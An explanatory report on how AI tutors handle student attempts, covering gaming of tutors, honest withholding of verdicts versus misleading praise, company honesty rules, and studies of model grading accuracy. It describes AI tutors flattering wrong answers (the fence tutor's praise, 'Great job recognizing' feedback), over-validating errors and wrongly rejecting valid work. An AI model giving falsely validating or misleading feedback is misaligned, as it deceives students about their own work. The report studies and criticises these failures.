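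In 2004, Ryan Baker and colleagues observed classes using an intelligent tutoring system for mathematics and saw students exploit its feedback and help to get answers, for example by entering one number after another or clicking through the hints to the last one. They called this *gaming the system*. Of the ways students avoided work, gaming was the most strongly associated with poor learning. Students who frequently gamed the system scored substantially lower on the later test than students with similar prior knowledge who never did. The study was observational, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between these students. Baker and colleagues thought a feeling of helplessness, or a concern with getting marks, explained the behaviour better than boredom with the subject.

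Letting students try until they are right isn't harmful in itself. Researchers call this *answer-until-correct* feedback, and teaching machines used it in the 1920s. In a study Michael Epstein and colleagues reported in 2002, students scratched a coating off multiple-choice cards to see whether they had picked the right option. They later corrected more of their first mistakes than students who had used ordinary answer sheets. In 2007, Andrew Butler, Jeffrey Karpicke and Henry Roediger compared the method with showing the right answer after one try, and found no difference in what people remembered later. So retries may help memory no more than a correction does, at least for facts from a reading passage. The risk is that students use retries to avoid thinking.

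### Making guesses less profitable

The most promising remedy is to ask for a reason with every attempt. A student who has reached 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 by elimination then has to explain where the 10 comes from, and a student whose two mistakes cancel out will reveal the faulty reasoning. In 2002, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger tested a simple form of this with a geometry tutor, in which some students had to name the rule behind each step. Those students understood the material better than students who only solved the problems. However, explaining every step is tiresome, and free-text reasons are much harder for a program to judge than equations, so a tutor that asks for them may give more wrong verdicts.

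Limiting retries is easier. With three tries, a blind guesser who is told "too high" or "too low" finds a number from 1 to 100 only 7% of the time. But the same guesser succeeds 75% of the time with three tries at a four-option question, so the limit has to suit the format. If the tutor explains the solution when the tries run out, a student can get it by submitting rubbish. The fence tutor was open to this because its code counted the tutor's replies, whatever the participant had written, so six rounds of "idk" would have unlocked the solution. A designer could instead count only attempts that differ sensibly from the previous one.

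Delaying the verdict until the student has finished a set of problems stops guess-and-check almost completely. In the experiment by Butler, Karpicke and Roediger, people who got delayed feedback also remembered more than those who got it at once. That result comes from factual questions, where one error doesn't lead to the next. A student who misunderstands gates and gets no feedback for ten problems will practise the misunderstanding on all of them, so delay suits revision better than a first lesson.

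The last remedy is to change the numbers after a wrong attempt. If the yard now has 620 feet of fencing and a 12-foot gate, the student can't reuse an answer found by elimination in the old problem. This works well when the answer is a number but badly for the fence equation, because a student who has learned that "plus 10" is wrong will write "minus 12" without understanding why.

Even with these measures, a verdict still gives away some information. That is acceptable if a student can learn more easily by thinking about the problem than by questioning the tutor. For most problems, it seems enough for the tutor to give a plain verdict on every serious attempt, ask for the student's reasoning and limit rapid retries.

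### Declining to tell and misleading

A tutor can honestly withhold its verdict for a turn, along with the solution, if it tells the student it is doing so. It might say, "I won't tell you yet whether that's right. Try it with x = 100 and see how much fence you'd need." This doesn't mislead the student, who knows that the tutor has a verdict and is withholding it.

The test in that reply works well for many students. With x = 100, the equation x + 2y = 500 gives y = 200. The fence then needs 100 feet on one side, 90 on the side with the gate and 200 on each of the others. That comes to 590 feet, 90 more than the daycare has. But a student who thinks the gated side needs no fence at all will add 100, 200 and 200, get exactly 500 and feel sure the equation is right. Students can't catch some mistakes with any check they run alone, so someone else eventually has to tell them whether their work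 is correct.

Unlike withholding a solution, misleading a student leaves them with a false belief about their work. The plainest case is a false verdict, such as calling the incorrect equation x + 2y = 500 correct to encourage the student. A milder case is feigned doubt, such as saying "Hmm, I'm not sure about this, what do you think?" when the system has already marked the equation wrong. Praise can mislead even when it contains no false statement. A student who asks whether an equation is right and hears "great thinking!" will naturally take that as a yes.

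Silence is the hardest case because saying nothing isn't normally a lie, but it can still mislead, depending on what the student expects. If the tutor has confirmed every correct answer so far and then passes over the next answer without comment, an alert student will infer that it is wrong. A student who expects to hear about mistakes will infer that it is right. One of them will be misled, so a tutor that sometimes withholds verdicts should announce the policy.

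A tutor that withholds its verdict should do so for right and wrong attempts alike. If students hear "I won't tell you yet" only when they are wrong, they can infer that they are wrong.

### What the fence tutor said

In the chat that Asher and colleagues print, the fence tutor responded to x + 2y = 500 twice with praise and never said it was wrong. The first time, it praised the participant for using the variables x and y, which the problem required. The second time, it praised the participant for wanting to subtract the gate's opening, although the participant had subtracted a whole side.

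The participant returned to the same wrong equation, which suggests that they had not realised it was wrong. One chat is not enough to establish that, but telling them explicitly that it was wrong might have saved a turn.

The tutor then gave away far more than a verdict would have. It asked whether the gate took up the entire side or "just a 10-foot section", and how to write that side "if we only subtract the 10-foot opening". This wording gave the student both the operation and the number. In the table's terms, the tutor withheld the remark that leaves eleven possible equations and made one that leaves only one. Saying "That equation isn't right yet. Does the gate take up the whole side?" would have been franker and revealed less.

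The model was instructed to give a verdict only when the equation was correct, so the Socratic group was the only one in the experiment not guaranteed to be told when an answer was wrong. Its students still did somewhat better on the practised skills, which suggests that withholding the verdict does limited harm when the conversation usually ends with the right equation. A student who closes the chat early may get neither the verdict nor the right equation.

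A common way of scoring tutors would miss the problem. Zhao and colleagues rate whether a tutor recognises a mistake, and they count a question aimed at the mistake as recognition. They also rate tone, which they say should be neither discouraging nor "falsely validating", but their labels distinguish only softened corrections from blunt ones. Praise followed by a guiding question counts as softened, so the reply about the 10-foot section would earn full marks on both scales, though it might well fail on leakage.

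### How human tutors say no

Tutors have long responded to errors the way the fence tutor does. In the early 1990s, Mark Lepper and colleagues studied unusually successful tutors of primary-school mathematics and found that they seldom told a child that an answer was wrong. Instead, the tutors asked a question that implied it or sent the child back to the step with the error. Barbara Fox, who analysed recordings of tutoring sessions in the same period, noticed that students expected quick agreement after a correct step, so they took a pause as a sign that something was wrong.

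Other researchers thought tutors were too polite. In 1995, Natalie Person, Arthur Graesser and colleagues described ordinary, mostly untrained tutors who were reluctant to give negative feedback and sometimes responded warmly to answers full of errors. They argued that the rules of polite conversation can get in the way of teaching. In 2010, Sidney D'Mello, Blair Lehman and Person reported that expert tutors in their recordings gave immediate, direct feedback that differed clearly for right, partly right and wrong answers.

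These findings don't fit together neatly, since the tutors taught different subjects to students of different ages and the researchers defined expertise differently. Still, even the indirect tutors in Lepper's and Fox's studies conveyed that something was wrong. A child sitting beside an adult can hear a change of tone or see the adult look back at line two. A language model's messages have the same cheerful style whether the work is right or wrong, and any delay before they appear means nothing. A softened correction that works in speech can therefore go unnoticed in chat. Text-based tutors probably need to be more explicit than human ones, but they can still be kind, as in "Not right yet, but you've spotted that the gate matters."

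### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The companies that make the underlying models publish rules on withholding information and on deception. These rules were not written mainly for tutors, but they apply to tutors too.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* permits a model to withhold information but generally prohibits lying about it. In one example, a hidden instruction tells the model never to use a certain word, and a user asks whether the instructions mention that word. The model should decline to answer, and a false "no" is a violation. In another example, closer to tutoring, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The approved reply begins "I can't answer in miles" and gives the distance in kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment counts as misleading. By analogy, a tutor should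 say "I can't give you the equation, but yours isn't right yet."

OpenAI's general rule is that the model "must not quietly apply those instructions in a way that would mislead" the user, with an exception for instructions explicitly marked as confidential. OpenAI also allows a lie as a last resort, when even a refusal would expose a designated secret, but an answer key hardly needs that much protection.

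The confidentiality rules require the model to protect private material that a developer has supplied, which could include the reference solution, and not to disclose it even in forms "that could enable reconstruction". Taken literally, this forbids verdicts, because a student who gets enough of them can always reconstruct the answer. A model that follows the rule too literally might therefore refuse to say whether an equation is right. OpenAI encourages developers to mark what the model may share, and a tutor's developer could easily do so with an instruction such as "Keep the correct equation private. Always tell the student whether their own equation is correct."

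OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) later announced added principles for users aged 13 to 17, the age of many students who use these tutors. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some of the spec's rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers can change.

In *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude not to lie or actively deceive people, even through white lies or selective but true statements that create a false impression. Empty praise for a wrong equation comes close to that description. Claude may choose what to emphasise and decline to reveal things, and businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it discusses, but it should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. The accompanying announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, lists balancing honesty with compassion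 among the difficult trade-offs, and tutors face this one often. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, but Anthropic notes that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it, so a school can't assume that it governs every Anthropic product.

Both companies thus allow a tutor to withhold the solution but expect it not to mislead the student about the attempt. The documents describe intended behaviour, which the models don't always match, particularly when a student disputes a verdict.

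### Is Socratic questioning a pretence?

Someone might object that a Socratic tutor is already being dishonest when it asks a question whose answer is in its instructions, such as the perimeter of a yard with no gate. People normally ask questions because they want to know the answer, so the tutor seems to be feigning ignorance. It would then be odd to forbid feigned doubt, since the whole method depends on it.

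A tutor can honestly ask a question it can already answer. The standard defence is the distinction the philosopher John Searle drew in *Speech Acts* (1969) between real questions, where the speaker wants to know the answer, and exam questions, where the speaker wants to know whether the hearer knows it. A teacher who asks a pupil to multiply seven by eight deceives nobody, and neither does a tutor, since the student knows the tutor could solve the problem. The question also lets the tutor find out what the student understands.

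But the reply only covers questions that students recognise as exam questions. A tutor that says "I wonder whether the gate matters here" is claiming a curiosity it doesn't have. A tutor that asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers is giving a verdict, even though the question sounds neutral, and students quickly learn to recognise it. Leaving out the verdict can also be misleading when students do recognise an exam question. In a study of classroom talk published in 1979, Hugh Mehan found that lessons tend to follow a pattern in which the teacher asks, a student answers and the teacher evaluates the answer. The convention that makes an exam question honest therefore also leads students to expect to hear how they did, so a tutor that doesn't tell them misleads them.

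Socrates follows this principle in Plato's *Meno*, the most famous example of the Socratic method. He asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy proposes sides of four feet, and Socrates has him work out that the area would be sixteen square feet when they need eight. The boy then tries three feet and gets nine. Both times he counts the squares himself, so he knows he has failed. Socrates then draws the diagonal that solves the problem, so by the standards of *EduFair-Bench* he leaks the answer.

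### When the tutor can't tell

Sometimes the honest feedback is that the tutor can't judge the attempt. One of Gohr and colleagues' design goals is that feedback should not sound authoritative when there is no reason for confidence. Ideally, the system would say when it doesn't understand the question, can't solve it or can't tell whether a solution is correct. This matters more for proofs than for equations, because code can check whether two equations are equivalent, but no test that simple exists for a page of argument in a first-year student's own words.

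What the tutor should say next depends on why it is uncertain. If a student writes 2x + 2y − g = 500 without explaining g, the tutor can't tell whether the equation is right, so it can ask what g stands for, which is a real question in Searle's sense. If the work breaks off in the middle, the tutor should ask for the rest. The Imperial system has a preliminary check for incomplete submissions. If the mathematics is beyond the tutor, asking the student more questions won't help, so it should say which parts it could follow and suggest asking a teacher.

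Gohr and colleagues want the system to try as hard as a human would to understand a badly expressed solution, but they accept that it may criticize very unclear work almost as harshly as wrong work. That is defensible for proofs, where clarity is part of the task. The tutor should still distinguish "I couldn't follow this" from "this is false", so that the student knows whether to rewrite the solution or rethink it.

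A tutor that said "I can't tell" about every attempt would never reveal the solution or give a wrong verdict, but it would be useless. It would also be dishonest whenever the system had a verdict, as the fence tutor did from its code. Students should be able to distinguish "I can't tell" from "I won't tell you yet" so they know whether to seek help elsewhere or keep working.

The feedback instructions that Gohr and colleagues print tell the model to be objective, precise, clear and specific, and not to give undue credit to poor solutions, but they don't tell it what to do when it is unsure. A model with only those instructions is likely to give a confident verdict anyway. A developer who wants the model to admit doubt should ask for that explicitly, then check that it does so on the attempts it would otherwise misjudge.

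## How accurately do language models judge student work?

Language models now rarely misjudge a typed final answer when they have the answer key. They misjudge work much more often when a student takes an unexpected route, makes a plausible mistake partway through, or reaches the right answer for a wrong reason, which is also when a wrong verdict harms the student most.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

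Suppose 100 students hand in an equation for the fence problem and 90 of them are right. A program that replied "Correct" to everybody would be 90% accurate, but it would also tell the ten students who needed help that they were right. If only 40 students were right, the same program would be 40% accurate.

This problem does not affect the over-validation and over-rejection rates, because the first is calculated only over wrong attempts and the second only over valid alternatives.

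The program that always replies "Correct" has an over-validation rate of 100% and an over-rejection rate of 0% in both classes. One that always replied "Wrong" would have the opposite rates. Either rate is not very informative alone, because a tutor can get it down to 0% by giving every student the same verdict.

### Seven models on steps of logic proofs

Yasir and colleagues published the most careful measurement of both rates in May 2026. They took 516 unfinished proofs from the records of an undergraduate logic tutor. Their graph lists every valid next step for each proof, so the correct verdict did not depend on a marker's opinion.

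Seven language models played both student and tutor. As the student, each model wrote a next step for all 516 proofs, named the rule and earlier statements it used, and explained its reasoning. As the tutor, it labelled a step as optimal (on a shortest route to the conclusion), valid but longer, or wrong. The models judged every step three times, each time with a different amount of the expert solution shown, but the amount made almost no difference. This produced 516 × 7 × 3 = 10,836 verdicts.

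Yasir and colleagues scored the labels with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the steps the model calls wrong that are actually wrong, and recall is the share of all the wrong steps that the model finds. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1. For example, if a model calls ten steps wrong and is right about six, and the work contains twelve wrong steps in total, then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.55.

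| Model | F1, optimal steps | F1, valid alternatives | F1, wrong steps | Over-rejection | Over-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.49–0.57 | 0.40–0.42 | 39% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.04–0.09 | 13% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.00–0.17 | 0.45–0.55 | 91% | 6% |

All seven models recognised the expected step almost every time, but they made different errors when a step differed from the expected one. Gemini accepted most of these steps and Llama rejected most of them, while GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted some and wrongly rejected others, with a moderate number of each error. DeepSeek-R1 behaved much like Gemini, and OpenAI's o3 much like GPT-4.1.

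The complexity of the formula did not reliably affect how accurately the models judged valid alternatives or wrong steps, while the choice of model accounted for more than 95% of the variation in performance. Yasir and colleagues think the models failed because they checked how closely a step resembled the expert's instead of whether it followed from the earlier statements.

The written feedback had similar faults. In one example, a simulated student claimed that "if B, then not N" was the contrapositive of "if not B, then not N". The contrapositive is "if N, then B". The tutor's reply began "Great job recognizing" and repeated the mistake as if it were correct. Two human raters scored samples of the feedback and gave the lowest scores for identifying the error and for suggesting a useful next step.

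These rates don't predict how well today's models would judge a real student's work, because newer models have replaced all three in the table and the students were simulated. The total of 10,836 is also only possible if each model judged steps it had written itself. A model may well accept a mistake it has just made, so over-validation might be lower for real students' errors. The comparison between models is rough because each judged a different set of steps. The study is better evidence that confirming expected work and judging unexpected work are separate abilities.

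### Fifty attempts, three tutors

As an example of what these rates would mean, a class might submit 50 steps that depart from the optimal route, of which 20 are valid alternatives and 30 are wrong.

| Model | Valid alternatives rejected (of 20) | Wrong steps accepted (of 30) | Right verdicts (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | About 8 | About 9 | 33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 3 | About 21 | 26 |
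| Llama 3.3 70B | About 18 | About 2 | 30 |

Llama looks better than Gemini here only because most of the steps are wrong. In a stronger class with 40 valid alternatives and ten wrong steps, Gemini would go from the worst of the three judges to the best, with about 38 correct verdicts, compared with about 32 for GPT-4.1 and only 13 for Llama.

The students would also learn to interpret the tutors' judgments differently. In the first class, Gemini would approve 38 steps, 21 of them wrong, so a step it approved would be more likely wrong than right. Llama would call 46 of the 50 steps wrong, so a student would learn almost nothing about a step from hearing Llama call it wrong.

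Which error is worse depends partly on how the student responds. Over-validation, or accepting a wrong step, is harder to notice in use because the student has no reason to look at the step again. When a tutor rejects a valid step, the student may protest or ask a teacher. But beginners often lack the confidence to protest, so over-rejection may lead them to abandon a sound method.

### The correct-answer trap

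The logic study required a valid reason for each step, but most school exercises require only an answer, so a student can be right by accident. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) measured how often models overlook faulty reasoning because the answer is correct.

Imran and Bulathwela used 20,964 responses from real students to 15 mathematics questions on Eedi, the platform from the LearnLM trial. Each response contained an answer and the student's explanation, and expert raters had labelled both. About 60% of the responses gave a right answer with sound reasoning, 38% gave a wrong answer with a visible misconception, and the remaining 2% (343 responses) gave a right answer with wrong reasoning. The researchers tested five models on a sample of 500 responses and on 61 of those 343.

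T5-small, a small model trained on Eedi responses, detected the faulty reasoning in 57% of the 61 cases. Gemini 3 Flash detected it in 84%, with a plausible range of 72% to 91%, and accepted 94% of the sound explanations. Two Llama models detected about as many of the faulty explanations as Gemini did, but they accepted only 55% and 68% of the sound ones.

The 84% is a favourable figure because the instructions warned the model about right answers with bad reasoning. With a prompt from earlier research, detection on the same cases was only 59%. Giving Gemini more time to think slightly lowered its overall score.

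The problem is worse because faulty reasoning behind a right answer is rare. It turned up in only 1.6% of the test sample, and Gemini raised about 4.3 false alarms for each case it found. In 1,000 responses, it would catch about 13 of the 16 students with this fault and wrongly flag nearly 60 others. A teacher who followed up every warning would spend most of the time on students whose work was fine.

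Two of the 15 questions produced 71% of the cases. One was (−8) − (−5). Some students reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer must be negative because the question contains negatives, so they get −3, which is correct. The same reasoning gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. The other question was to find A in A/10 = 9/15, and students can reach 6 through mechanical steps without understanding proportion. The equation 2y = 24 almost never caused the problem, because students who misunderstand equations don't reach y = 12 by chance.

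A question writer can often keep a faulty rule from giving the right answer by testing common misconceptions on the chosen numbers and changing the numbers if one does. Changing the numbers wouldn't help the tutor in the fence problem, because a student who thinks the gate "uses up" fence and then puts the minus sign on the wrong side will get a correct equation for a gate of any width.

### How well do human markers agree?

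Even experts disagree about what mark to give an attempt that runs to several lines. A model can't agree perfectly with two people who disagree with each other, so the fair standard for a model is how well human markers agree among themselves.

Gohr and colleagues had two experts mark 65 answers to undergraduate proof questions, and the experts gave exactly the same mark only 32.3% of the time. The best language models' marks correlated with the experts' reconciled marks at least as well as the two experts' own marks correlated with each other. This comparison slightly favors the models, because the reconciled marks should contain fewer mistakes than either expert's own.

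Results were less encouraging in a different proof course. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of a solution 87% of the time. A language model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On one sub-question that depended on earlier ones, the two groups agreed in 93% of cases, but the model agreed with either group in only a third.

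When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error. The model instead marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's, so over-rejection also occurred on real coursework.

Several more recent models also marked too harshly in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026). Six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, marked 28 students' answers to seven open questions in a discrete mathematics exam. The original instructions demanded explicit evidence and complete justification. When Sapkota and Murshed told the models to give credit for valid ideas in imperfect form, every model's marks came closer to the human marks. Claude Opus 4.7's average error on the exam total fell from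 16.3 points to 11.1.

Even then, the models gave the same mark as the human for at most 22% of answers on average. The smallest average error on the total was eight points, when the human totals spanned only about 30. More lenient instructions didn't always help to separate strong students from weak ones. With them, the correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. One sentence in the prompt can make a model stricter or more lenient, but that mostly replaces one kind of wrong verdict with the other. The study had no second set of human marks, so some of the disagreement may come from the human marking.

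Many marking studies measure agreement between two markers with quadratic weighted kappa. It is 1 when the markers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, and a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. A common rule of thumb in automated scoring is that an acceptable system needs a kappa of at least 0.70.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., October 2026) applied that standard to very hard material. The researchers planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed proofs to mark from 0 to 7. Two experts reached a kappa of 0.76, giving the same mark 58% of the time and coming within a point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 14 models reached 0.70, even when given the correct solution and the marking scheme. Without those, the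 best model reached 0.53.

In single marking attempts, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave about 0.7 too few. Planted errors are a hard test because the proof around them reads like an expert's. First-year students' mistakes are often larger and easier to see, but their writing is harder to follow.

Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, to mark handwritten undergraduate exams one criterion at a time. The model agreed with the original examiner more closely (kappa 0.727) than pairs of human markers agreed with each other (average kappa 0.551). It may have learned the examiner's habits from the training examples, which is useful for consistent marking but doesn't mean it judges mathematics better than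 the human markers do.

People can disagree about marks and still agree on whether an answer is right. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% in mathematics competitions that mark each solution only as right or wrong. A tutor usually needs to judge whether an answer is right and point to the error, and it rarely has to decide between four points and five. So exam studies probably understate how well models could do at a tutor's main task, though they show where the models misread students.

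### Photographed handwriting

Students often do mathematics on paper and send the tutor a photo. The tutor has to read the work before judging it, and can fail at either step.

When language models grade clear university work against a detailed marking scheme, their main difficulty is now reading what the student wrote. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, tested three models on 600 photographed answers from courses in numerical methods and dynamics. The instructors had divided each marking scheme into five to nine items, such as whether the student had used the right formula. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the instructors on 95% of the items overall, ranging from 89% to 99% depending on the question. Misreading the photo accounted for 87% of its errors.

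Some misreadings favoured the student. When a photo was blurred or sideways, the model occasionally reported a correct answer that wasn't on the paper. Gemini 3 Flash ticked items the instructor hadn't about 2.5 times as often as it missed items the instructor had ticked. A tutor with the reference solution in its prompt could therefore praise a student for work that appears only in that solution.

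Models also rejected some valid alternative answers. The marking scheme for one question accepted either a vector or its exact opposite, but GPT-5.1 still rejected some of the reversed vectors. In other cases, a student gave a rounded decimal instead of an exact fraction, and the model miscalculated and marked the answer wrong. Ordinary code could have judged most of these answers correctly.

A model can judge most items correctly and still make at least one mistake on many students' work. On the question with five items per student, Gemini 3 Flash judged 89% of items correctly. If its errors were random, it would have judged all five items correctly for only 56% of students. The true figure is probably higher, since one bad photo can cause errors on several items at once. Levine and colleagues consider the model accurate enough for practice problems, as long as students know it makes mistakes.

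Schoolchildren's work is harder for models to judge. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on 2,030 images of real work by American school students, including number lines, arrays of dots and other drawings. Teachers wrote some of the questions and answers about these images, and language models produced the rest from the teachers' descriptions. The models did worst on questions about whether the student was right and what had gone wrong. On simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the decimal point was in the right place, some models did little better than guessing.

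Poor image quality accounted for only part of the models' difficulty. When Lucy and colleagues neatly redrew a sample of the images, the models still described correct work better than incorrect work. Giving the models a teacher's written description of what was on the page improved their answers to questions about correctness, but they still did worse on those questions than on other questions without a description.

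These results seem to contradict those of Levine and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. The models grading university work had a marking scheme that listed specific items to check, so much of the judgement had already been made, and the photos mostly contained formulas. The models grading schoolwork had to work out what a child had meant by a drawing and whether it was right. These models were also a little older. A tutor that receives photos from young children and has no marking scheme faces a task much closer to grading the schoolwork.

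*TutorBench*, a broader test by Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, contains 1,490 tutoring situations from six subjects, 828 of which include an image of a student's work. Experts wrote a checklist for each situation, and an LLM judge decided whether a reply met each item. In 2025, leading models met about 53% of the items that involved identifying a student's correct or incorrect steps. The best models' overall scores were only two or three percentage points lower when the situation included an image.

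Srinivasa and colleagues kept only situations in which at least three of five models had scored below half, so the 53% isn't the accuracy a student should expect. The human experts also agreed with each other on only 75% of the checklist ratings. The test is more useful for tracking progress, which has been uneven. On Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard in November 2026, Meta's Muse Spark led with 68.6. GPT-5.4 Pro followed with 56.6, barely ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, with 55.7. These scores cover explanations and hints as well as judging, so Muse Spark's lead doesn't show that it judges student work better.

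### Code, short answers and essays

For programming exercises, running the student's code is a better check than asking a language model whether it works. Good tests rarely reject correct programs, however unusual their design, because they check only behavior. They can still approve a program that fails on untested cases or merely prints the expected outputs, which is the programming version of the correct-answer trap. A language model that reads the code may catch these problems.

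In 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported on a competition in which the best essay-scoring programs agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. Les Perelman disputed the analysis and argued that the programs relied heavily on essay length. In a companion competition on short answers in science and reading, the programs did clearly worse than human markers. Short answers are marked on whether the student has made a particular point, which a fluent paragraph can easily miss.

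Language models understand such answers far better than those programs did, but a tutor can still give an essay a plausible mark without noticing that its central claim is false. Sapkota and Murshed describe earlier research on short answers that recommends using a language model as a second opinion alongside a human marker. A tutor working alone is safer commenting on particular claims that it can check against the course material than judging the whole essay.

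### Is a good solver a good judge?

Being able to solve a problem is almost enough for a language model to mark a final answer, since it can work out the answer and compare. To judge a worked solution, the model must also follow the student's reasoning, including reasoning it would never have produced. It must find the first place where the argument fails and decide whether a missing line is a gap or a reasonable shortcut, without assuming that the student meant what a good solver would have meant.

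Lucy and colleagues found that models sometimes describe incorrect student work as if it were correct. When asked how many squares a student had drawn to represent cups of red paint, one model answered nine, the number in a correct solution, but the student had drawn twelve. For four of the models, between 29% and 35% of the wrong descriptions of incorrect work matched what students with correct solutions had done. Lucy and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, since developers mostly train models on correct mathematics and reward them for producing it.

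In 2024, Nico Daheim and colleagues published about 1,000 step-by-step solutions in which teachers had marked the first wrong step, and found that the language models of the time struggled to locate it. The models were better at confirming correct solutions than at recognising incorrect ones. In later work, that pattern didn't hold for every model. On the yes-or-no questions about school work, some models overlooked errors and others reported errors that weren't there. Even models from the same company differed, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade will keep the same bias.

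Later tests also measure the skills involved separately. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents KMP-Bench, a test built from school mathematics up to eighth grade. The model must decide whether a solution is correct, name the first wrong step, explain why it is wrong and correct the solution. A model can therefore earn credit for the correction while failing at the diagnosis, for example by ignoring the student's work and solving the problem from scratch.

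Another part of KMP-Bench compares tutors' replies in whole conversations, and there mathematical skill was no advantage. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which was trained specially for mathematics, scored 24% on giving feedback, while the general model of the same size scored 52%. MathTutorBench, a 2025 benchmark by Jakub Macina, Daheim and colleagues, likewise found that skill at solving problems didn't translate directly into good teaching. These models and benchmarks are no longer new, and the scores measure more than whether a model judges work correctly. In the logic study, though, o3, which reasons at length before it answers, judged no better than GPT-4.1, which doesn't.

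Solving ability still matters. A model that can't solve an olympiad problem has little basis for judging a proof, which is why model scores in the study by Ospanov and colleagues fell so far without a reference solution. Stronger models also did better on the correct-answer trap, where Gemini 3 Flash found far more faulty reasoning than T5-small but didn't call work faulty as readily as the Llama models did. Being able to solve the problem seems to be necessary for judging unfamiliar work but isn't enough, so a school that chooses a tutor by its results in mathematics competitions isn't measuring how well the tutor judges student work.

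### Which verdicts a tutor can rely on

In the fence problem, almost any recent model will recognise the expected equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. It will also recognise a plainly wrong final answer when the tutor has the answer key. Even the small models that Imran and Bulathwela trained classified at least 98% of the wrong answers correctly.

A good model can usually judge the rearranged equation, 2x + 2y = 510, correctly too. But models sometimes reject equivalent forms, and code can check this one with certainty, so a developer has no good reason to have the model judge it.

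Longer work needs more caution. Current models can usually give useful comments on a page of algebra or a proof, and their verdicts are more reliable when they have specific criteria and clear typed text. They are least reliable when the method is unusual, steps are missing, or the work is a child's drawing in a poor photo. A tutor can ask the student to confirm its reading of a photo before judging the work, which would expose many of the errors that Levine and colleagues found. No current result supports letting a model alone decide a mark that counts.

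A student might write the right equation for a daycare's fence but explain it by saying that the gate "uses up" ten feet of fence. A good model will often notice the faulty explanation, but most of its warnings about right answers will be false alarms. The tutor should therefore confirm the equation and ask a question, such as how much fence the daycare would need if the gate were twice as wide. A student with faulty reasoning will probably answer that the daycare needs more fence, and the question takes only half a minute for a student with sound reasoning.

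## Do the answer key and the order to withhold distort the verdict?

A developer has to decide whether to show the tutor the reference solution. A tutor that sees it can compare the student's work with it, but may leak it or reject an equivalent equation, such as 2x + 2y = 510 when the key has 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Hiding the solution prevents the tutor from copying it into a reply, but the tutor then has to judge every attempt unaided. On average, a correct key makes verdicts more accurate, mostly by helping the tutor catch wrong work, but a wrong key lowers accuracy more than a correct one raises it. Little is known about how the order to withhold solutions affects verdicts.

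### What a correct key adds

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark the same 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions with and without the official solution. The models' combined mark differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks without the solution and by 8.3% with it. Individual human markers differed from their majority by 5.1%.

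On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the answer key did not reduce the error, which was 7.9% without it and 8.4% with it. The error on the other 499 answers therefore fell from about 19% to about 8%. Yeadon and colleagues also told the models to be strict when they supplied the key, so that instruction may explain some of the improvement. The answers came from GPT-3.5, an older language model, not from students.

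A correct final answer in the prompt doesn't guarantee sound feedback either. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) covers a statistics course in which 70 students took a mock exam. It reports errors in the model's feedback on most of the 38 tasks, even though the instructors had supplied the answers.

The reference solution may use a different method from the student's, which is part of the difficulty. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked models to find the first wrong step in the roughly 1,000 flawed solutions that Daheim and colleagues had published. In one of them, the student introduces an unknown x and takes six steps, while the reference takes three and has no x. A model given that reference still has to work out how the two solutions correspond. So Srivatsa and colleagues tried a third condition, in which the model first rewrote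 the reference solution to follow the student's method.

| Model | No solution | Reference solution | Solution rewritten to the student's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45% | 30% | 19% |

The reference solution helped most models, and rewriting it helped the weaker Llama model most. For the fence problem, a student might reason that the fence and the gate together go all the way round, which gives 2x + 2y = 510 directly. A key rewritten to follow that reasoning would be much easier to compare with the student's work.

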